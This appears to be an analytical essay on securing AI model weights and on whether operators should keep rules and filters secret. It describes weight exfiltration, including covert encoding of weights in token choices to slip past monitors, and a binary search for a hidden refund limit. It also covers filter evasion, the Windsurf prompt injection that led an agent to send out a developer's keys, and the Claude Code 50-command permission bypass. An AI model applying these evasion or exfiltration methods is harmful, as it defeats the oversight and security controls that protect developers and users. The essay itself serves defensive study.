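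The phrase "sophisticated insiders" may also cover employees of cloud companies. Developers keep their weights on machines that belong to these companies, and some of the companies' employees can reach the machines physically or through software. If they count, Anthropic's exclusion covers people it neither hires nor supervises.

Anthropic expects the problem to get worse for three reasons, according to a summary on ai.rud.is. It keeps adding computers from suppliers whose security varies, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than companies' defences, and every obstacle to distillation makes theft more attractive by comparison. The third reason is plausible for a developer who wants a cheap source of reasoning data, but breaking into Anthropic would still require much rarer skills than opening accounts under false names.

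Better security would slow the companies down. Rosen says in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) that they would need to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Researchers who have to ask permission for every experiment will run fewer experiments. Companies also have little reason to pay to protect outsiders whom a thief could attack with a stolen model. That is an argument for regulation, and Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies should "be required to do a lot more". Rosen wants the government to help by sharing classified threat assessments and its own experts.

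Security specialists had given similar warnings for years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, argued that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work. Anthropic has since promised to do ambitious research into stopping the best-resourced attackers and to keep complete logs of its important AI development work. thezvi describes the progress so far as marginal.

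### Limiting outbound data

Model weights are much larger than most secrets. RAND notes that a frontier model's files can take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Developers can take advantage of this by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic includes such a limit in the protections it designed against non-state attackers.

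Sending *S* bytes over a connection of *b* bits per second takes

t = 8S / b

seconds. The table applies this formula to files of different sizes, assuming that the thief can use the whole connection without interruption.

| File | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt of 4,000 tokens | 16 kilobytes | About a thousandth of a second | 0.13 seconds |
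| Adapter for a fine-tuned model | 100 megabytes | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Largest LLaMA model of 2023 | 130 gigabytes | 2.9 hours | 12 days |
| Large model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days |
| The same large model, compressed to a quarter | 250 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A thief could copy a terabyte in about a day at 100 megabits a second. At 1 megabit a second it would take about three months, which gives the developer much more time to notice. Limiting the transfer rate does nothing to protect a system prompt and almost nothing to protect an adapter, because both are much smaller. It also would have done little to protect the documents Ding took. If his thousand files averaged a megabyte, copying them at the slower speed would have taken a little over two hours.

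Compression weakens the limit by reducing the amount of data in the weights. Developers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 to save memory, usually with a small loss of quality. The leaked Mistral model had this kind of compression. A thief can accept a greater loss of quality than a company with paying customers, and may be able to reverse some of it by training the copy further.

A thief can also use several connections. Ten machines limited to 1 megabit per second each can send 10 together, so the developer needs to limit the total. That limit also has to cover connections that look harmless. OpenAI's agents, for example, reached the internet through a server meant to give them approved software without direct internet access.

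The limit works best with other controls. Anthropic makes staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. In that hour, somebody using a stolen session could move 45 gigabytes at 100 megabits a second, but only 0.45 gigabytes at 1 megabit a second, so they would have to break in repeatedly to get a whole model. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to weights, allows only approved programs to run, and watches for unusual activity. By ai.rud.is's count, the August report lists ten such controls and blacks out its caveats for six of them. Anthropic has good reason to hide its weak points from attackers, but without the caveats readers can't tell how well the controls work.

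### Leaks through ordinary answers

A developer can't close every outbound connection, because it has to send answers to customers. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send 400 gigabytes a day, or an average of 37 megabits a second. Limiting all traffic to 1 megabit a second would shut the service down. The developer can instead send answers through a gateway that passes only text, and apply the strict limit to everything else.

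An intruder who controls the machines that generate answers could still hide weights in the text. When two words would do equally well, the choice between them can stand for a 0 or a 1. The reply looks normal to the customer, but someone who knows the code can recover the hidden data. If each token carried one bit, our service would leak 12.5 gigabytes a day, so a terabyte would take 80 days and the compressed version 20.

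The thief also has to collect the answers. If their customer accounts received 1% of them, extracting the compressed model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, and they would pay $10,000 a day at $10 per million tokens. This makes the method unattractive for a thief who has to rely on customer accounts. An attacker who could record the service's outgoing traffic would not have to wait that long or pay for the tokens.

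Developers can check answers for hidden data by having a second, trusted machine repeat some of them. Given the same weights, input and random numbers, it should choose nearly the same tokens. Small differences in how chips round numbers cause a few mismatches even when nothing is hidden, so the check has to allow for them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on downloadable models. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5%, with a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That would slow the attacker more than 200-fold, so the 20-day leak would take about eleven years. The defence fails if the intruder also controls the second machine, and repeating answers takes extra computing time.

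### Copy-resistant access and encrypted hardware

Most employees who work with a model need to run it but not copy it, so RAND recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without reading the files. A researcher could send the model questions or start a training run, but the software would block any attempt to download the weights. Such interfaces would have helped little in Ding's case, which involved design documents that engineers have to read to do their work.

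Such interfaces don't stop someone who takes over the underlying computer. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder with full control can then read them from memory. In *confidential computing*, the chip keeps the decrypted weights in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The chip sends a separate server proof of which program it is running, and the server checks that proof and releases the decryption key only to approved software.

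This is a strong defence against a dishonest administrator or a break-in at a cloud company, as long as the approved program has no flaws. It is weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which stole secrets from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors using less than $1,000 of equipment attached to the memory. An intelligence service could easily afford that equipment, so its main obstacle would be getting into the building.

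Getting into a data centre may be easier than it sounds. Every new AI data centre in the United States is vulnerable to Chinese espionage, according to a report described in Perrigo's TIME article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A thief who gets inside can also avoid the limit on outbound data by carrying the weights out, because a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. The developer then has to rely on locks, guards and searches, and on the stolen data being encrypted.

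## How exposed rules and filters help later attacks

An attacker can use stolen weights and prompts to plan fraud, data theft or a campaign to copy the model. How much they help depends on what the exposed rules cover and how hard those rules would have been for an outsider to discover by trial and error.

### What each kind of rule gives away

An attacker who learns a threshold, such as the refund assistant's $200 limit, knows how much passes without review. An escalation rule shows what triggers human review, so a fraudster who has read the line about three refunds in a day can stop at three and resume the next day.

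The wording of a filter reveals which messages it catches and which it lets through. If the shop's filter held back every message containing "lawyer" or "chargeback" (a demand that a bank reverse a payment), a fraudster who knew this would avoid both words. A list of tools reveals what an attacker could reach through the model, such as the payment software or customers' addresses.

An attacker who has stolen a model's weights can test attacks without the developer seeing them. Suppose a certain kind of request gets past the model's safety training once in 10,000 attempts. An attacker without the weights would typically need thousands of attempts that the developer could see, while one with the weights could find a working request in private and send it to the deployed model once.

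A copy of the weights also lets the attacker calculate how each small change to the input would affect the output. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) explains that this makes prompt injection more effective. Prompt injection means giving a system unauthorised instructions, for instance by hiding them in a web page or file it reads. Yang and colleagues similarly found that the prompt defence AREA leaked more to attackers who also had the weights.

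Hackers already rehearse conventional attacks in this way. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware, rebuilt the malware until the products no longer recognised it, and only then made it available for live operations.

An attacker with stolen weights can rehearse only against the model. Filters, counters and alerts that run as separate software aren't in the weights, so a request that works on the copy may still fail on the live system. A fraudster with the refund assistant's weights and prompt could practise every conversation without learning about a counter in the payment software. If the operator uses a downloadable model, anyone can practise on a copy without stealing the weights, though that copy won't include any private fine-tuning.

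### Finding the refund limit

Suppose a fraudster knows that the assistant pays claims below a limit at once and passes the rest to an employee, and that the limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $1,024. Each well-chosen claim halves the number of possible limits, so ten claims are enough to find it, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The fraudster first tries $512 and $256, which both go to an employee, and then $128, which the assistant pays. The next claims are $192, $224, $208, $200, $196, $198 and $199. The assistant pays $199 but passes on $200, so the limit is $200.

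Each of these claims needs a plausible order behind it, and five of the ten reach an employee. If the employee refuses all five and has a 10% chance of recognising each as part of a scheme, the chance of at least one discovery is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The rule about three refunds a day also slows the search. After three payments, the assistant sends every claim to an employee, whatever its size, so the search takes two days on a single account.

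A fraudster who has the leaked prompt doesn't need to submit the ten claims. A careful one might still check the threshold, since extracted text can be wrong, but two claims, for $199 and $200, would confirm it, and only one of them would reach an employee.

The leak saves the fraudster less work if they don't need the exact limit. After four claims in the halving search, they already know that $192 passes, which is only $7 below the maximum. They could also start at $25 and raise each claim by $25. That takes eight claims over three days, but only the last one, for $200, reaches an employee. The halving search uses the fewest trials but can attract more attention than this method.

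One way the shop could make the limit less useful is to have its payment software draw a new one at random for each order, from $151 to $250. A single answer would then reveal little about the next order, and the halving search could settle on a wrong number. The average limit would still be about $200, so employees would have roughly the same work if honest claims were spread evenly over the range. But two customers with identical $180 claims might get different treatment. The software would also have to keep the same limit for the same order, or a fraudster could resubmit a claim until a high limit came up. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) studies randomised rules more generally, including whether they could spread errors more evenly between groups of people.

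Another measure is a cumulative check in code that adds up each customer's refunds and escalates any claim that would take the 30-day total above $400.

The shop could also have the software alert its security staff when a customer makes a second claim of $180 to $199 within 30 days. If 2% of honest claims fall in that range and the amounts are unrelated, two claims by an honest customer would both fall in it about once in 2,500 times. The halving search would trigger the alert at $196.

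The table shows how much one account could take in 30 days by making three false claims a day, assuming that employees refuse every claim they see and that staff close the account at the end of the day if there is an alert.

| Protection | Fraudster expects only a fixed $200 limit | Fraudster knows the actual rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $200 limit | $17,910 | $17,910 |
| Random limit from $151 to $250 | About $9,130 | $13,500 |
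| Fixed limit and a 30-day total of $400 | $398 | $400 |
| Fixed limit and an alert near the limit | $597 | $16,110 |

Exposing the cumulative check costs the shop $2 per account. A fraudster can get around the check only by using more accounts, so it would help to count refunds by payment card or address too. The random limit helps only modestly, because anyone who knows the range can safely claim $150. The first figure in that row is also too high in practice, because employees would see about 44 of the 90 claims and would probably close the account early.

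The alert works very well until the fraudster learns about it. After that it hardly works, because they can claim $179 instead. Customers can't discover the alert by making claims, since it doesn't change the answers they receive. Secrecy therefore matters much more for the alert than for the limit. The shop has no reason to mention the alert in the system prompt, because the model doesn't need it and a customer might extract it.

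### Learning a filter by querying it

The refund limit is easy to find because it is a single number. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied filters that combine many features, such as the words in an email. A linear filter gives each feature *xᵢ* a weight *wᵢ* and blocks a message if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > T

where *T* is the threshold. Suppose that "prize" adds 3 points, "free" adds 2, "meeting" subtracts 1, and the threshold is 4. A message with the first two words scores 5, and the filter blocks it. If the sender adds "meeting", the score falls to 4 and the message gets through.

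Lowd and Meek assume that the attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it allows. The attacker changes the blocked message into the allowed one, one feature at a time, until the filter allows it. The last feature changed must affect the filter's decision. If the features are continuous, the attacker can then approach the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and measure the weights of the other features from there.

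When each feature is either present or absent, even finding out whether a particular one matters can be computationally intractable. But a spammer can evade a filter without fully understanding it, since they only need a message that passes and still sells the product. Lowd and Meek prove that, if all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, the attacker can find such a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only moderately with the size of the problem.

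They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The filters used almost 290,000 features, and the attacker tried 23,000 words from an English dictionary. The median attack took 261,000 queries against one filter and 119,000 against the other. With a list of only 1,000 common words, it took 25,000 and 10,000 queries. More than half of the resulting messages needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. These query counts exclude runs where the attack failed to find a starting point, which happened in 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

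An attacker who already knows the filter's weights needs no queries, because they can calculate the smallest change that would evade it. A leak would save ten trials in the refund example but more than 100,000 against these spam filters. The real saving might be smaller, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they say a spammer with some knowledge of the subject could use far fewer queries.

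*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the approach to a wider class of filters and shows how to find messages that pass without first working out the boundary between what a filter allows and what it blocks. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained an imitation of a language model's safety filter from its responses, so newer filters can also reveal their rules to people who query them.

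### People who adapt to a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers the case where everyone knows the rule, whereas Lowd and Meek's attacker has to discover it. In one example, a school admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books to improve their child's chances of admission.

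The paper models this as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule *f*, which gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A player called Contestant has features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*. Contestant chooses the *y* that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so Contestant makes a change only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved acceptance before they changed anything, and must anticipate their response when choosing a rule.

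Suppose our shop finds that customers with at least five past orders rarely commit fraud, and decides to pay their refunds without review. A sham order costs $10, and quick refunds are worth $40 to a customer. If the shop announces a minimum of five orders, customers with two, three or four will place sham orders to qualify. If it announces a minimum of eight, a customer with four orders would have to spend $40, as much as quick refunds are worth, while a customer with five could qualify for $30. The higher minimum separates the customers the shop trusts from the rest, even though everybody knows the rule. But honest customers with five, six or seven orders have to spend money or wait for a review.

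Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, as in the book example. For costs in general, even finding a good approximation is computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier when spammers adapted only a little. The method depends on features that are expensive to fake, so it doesn't help much with the refund limit, where a fraudster who writes $199 instead of $210 gives up only $11.

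### Experiments with and without knowledge of the rules

The best direct comparison comes from outside AI security, in a field experiment in Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, gave 1,557 people an app that recorded how they used their phones. In one test, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app's formula classed them as high earners. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only the reward.

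The formula rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. On average, people who hadn't seen it made fewer calls and sent more texts, which lowered their scores, while people who had seen it did the opposite. None of these changes was much larger than its standard error, so the pattern could be due to chance.

Across all the tests, showing people an ordinary formula raised its average error by 23%, from $4.00 to $4.93. The researchers also built a formula that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake. Showing people this formula raised its error by 13%, from $3.80 to $4.31, which was about 8% higher than the ordinary formula's error when kept secret. The participants were ordinary phone users playing for a few dollars, and professional fraudsters would probably make better use of a published rule.

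Experiments on AI systems rarely isolate how much knowing the rules helps an attacker. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) found that planted instructions succeeded 4.1% more often when they included the correct names of the user and the model, and slightly less often when the names were wrong. This shows that accurate information can help an attack, but a name is much less useful than an escalation rule.

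Researchers who propose defences test them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines one attacker who knows nothing about the defence and another who knows all of it. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses both fixed attacks and attacks built with knowledge of the defences and their order, and notes that the two kinds of test measure different things. An attack designed for a particular defence benefits from both the design work and the knowledge, so a higher success rate wouldn't show how much the knowledge contributed. A better test would give two equally skilled teams the same time and budget, and show only one of them the operator's rules.

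### Exposed rules in real cases

In the survey of 1,200 applications, a few exposed their rules for defending the underlying model, but Yang and colleagues don't report that anyone used these rules in an attack.

The coding agent Windsurf provides better evidence that a system prompt can help with an attack. In Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, a security researcher explains that they always start by checking a new system's prompt for tools an attacker could misuse. Windsurf's prompt listed a tool that read web pages without the user's approval. A request for a web page can also carry data out, so the researcher was able to hide instructions in a source file that made the agent send away a developer's secret keys. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* describes another flaw the researcher found by reading the prompt. A tool saved long-term memories without approval, so planted instructions could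 persist.

The prompt clearly made the researcher's work easier, though a patient user might have noticed both tools by watching the agent. The proposed remedies for the web tool are to ask for approval and to limit which sites the agent can contact without approval. They don't include hiding the prompt. The researcher reported the flaw in May 2025 and published it three months later, after Windsurf had stopped answering questions about a fix. The company then said it would work on one.

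Yang and colleagues also cite CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in an email-writing service called EmailGPT, as a case in which prompt leakage led to worse attacks. But Alshehri (2024), in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory*, writes only that a malicious user could make the service reveal its system prompt, carry out unwanted instructions, or both. NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, says the same. The leak and the takeover were results of the same weakness, and neither source suggests that an attacker needed the prompt to take over the service.

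In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, exposing a limit that played a part in a security flaw. Users of the program can list commands that it must never run. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that the security firm Adversa AI found the flaw within days of the leak. When a request chained together more than 50 commands, the program stopped checking the list and just asked the user for permission. Anthropic had added the limit because checking very long chains froze the interface.

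Somebody could have found the gap by experiment, but few people would think to try 51 commands. The source code contained both the limit and a comment that legitimate users wouldn't need so many commands. A leak can therefore reveal both that a threshold exists and what it is. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) says that Anthropic appeared to have fixed the flaw by 4 April. Adversa AI sells security testing and has a reason to make such flaws sound dramatic, but it showed the gap in a working test.

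Attackers also collect this kind of information without a leak. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes an unnamed AI developer that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the developer then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. A test of that size would cost a company little. The greater risk was that Anthropic would notice it and block the techniques before the campaign began. Anthropic doesn't say when it noticed.

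In the report's other example, Zhipu wanted to copy the cybersecurity skills of leading American models. After the safeguards on Claude Fable disrupted its attempts, Zhipu's employees moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker. They had learned this by trying the products.

### The argument over secrecy

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Adversa AI cites this principle against Claude Code's 50-command cap, although it gives the date as 1898 and omits the exception for the key. A secret refund limit would make a very weak key, though an operator might argue that it counts as one because the shop can change it just as easily. A modern 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a wrong guess doesn't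 reveal how close it was. The limit has only 1,024, and each claim can eliminate half of those that remain.

People who want operators to publish their rules, or at least to design them as if they were public, assume that secret rules become known. Hardt and colleagues write that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information may leak and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results. The high rate of prompt leakage in live applications supports this assumption. It is weaker for silent alerts, because outsiders can't test them by watching the system's answers.

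They also argue that a rule that works only while it is secret can fail without warning. This is hard to dispute, since people who learn a shop's refund limit won't tell the shop they know it.

Another premise is that operators can replace such rules with ones that work even when public, such as the $400 total and the higher minimum number of orders. But Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good decisions, and in Kenya even the formula designed for disclosure worked better when people couldn't see it.

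Some theorists go further and argue that secrecy can increase mistakes. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as the extra error that comes from hiding a rule already designed to resist gaming. They give a condition under which this price is positive, so that publishing is the better policy. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Each older rule counts *γ* times as much as the one after it. In some cases, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by

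1 / (1 − γ)

which is 10 when *γ* is 0.9. Honest people contribute to these mistakes too. An applicant who prepares for last year's admission rule may present themselves in a way that this year's rule rejects. These results concern the worst case in a simplified model, so a real shop shouldn't expect ten times as many errors. They do show that an operator can't assume secrecy is harmless.

Openness may also help outsiders find mistakes. Anthropic seems to have closed the gap in Claude Code within days of the leak, although attackers could read the same code in the meantime. Customers who are refused a refund or a loan also have an interest in knowing why, and Björkegren and colleagues point out that European data-protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

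Defenders of secrecy can accept that most rules get out eventually, because their main premise is that delay is valuable. The value of the delay depends on how long discovery takes compared with how often the rule changes. If the shop changes its refund limit every 30 days and a fraudster needs two days to find it, secrecy protects the shop for two days in every 30. If a spammer needs 119,000 queries and can send 1,000 a day, the search takes about four months, during which a company that retrains its filter monthly will have changed it several times. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of an old filter would help against a new one. It probably would if the new filter relied on much the same words.

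Secrecy also forces attackers to experiment where the operator can see them. The shop's employees get five chances to notice a fraudster who has to make ten claims, but none to notice one who has read the prompt.

The defenders' other premise, that secrecy has few drawbacks, is true of an alert in separate software but less true of rules in a system prompt, because the most effective protections for prompts tend to make ordinary answers worse. Constantly changing a secret rule also has drawbacks. Björkegren and colleagues simulated companies that retrain their models whenever people adapt, and found that the process could perform poorly, stabilize slowly or never stabilize.

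The two positions are easier to combine than they seem, because Kerckhoffs's principle allows a system to have secrets as long as it doesn't depend on one that is hard to replace or easy to discover. The shop can enforce the $400 total in code, where exposure does almost no harm, and keep the alert secret.

Keeping rules and filters secret delays attackers, but AI may shorten that delay. Anthropic writes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable, because AI helps intruders understand unusual computer systems quickly. This applies most clearly where trials take little effort and can be automated. An agent could send 12,000 chat messages overnight, but it could not test refund claims as easily, because each claim needs a plausible order.
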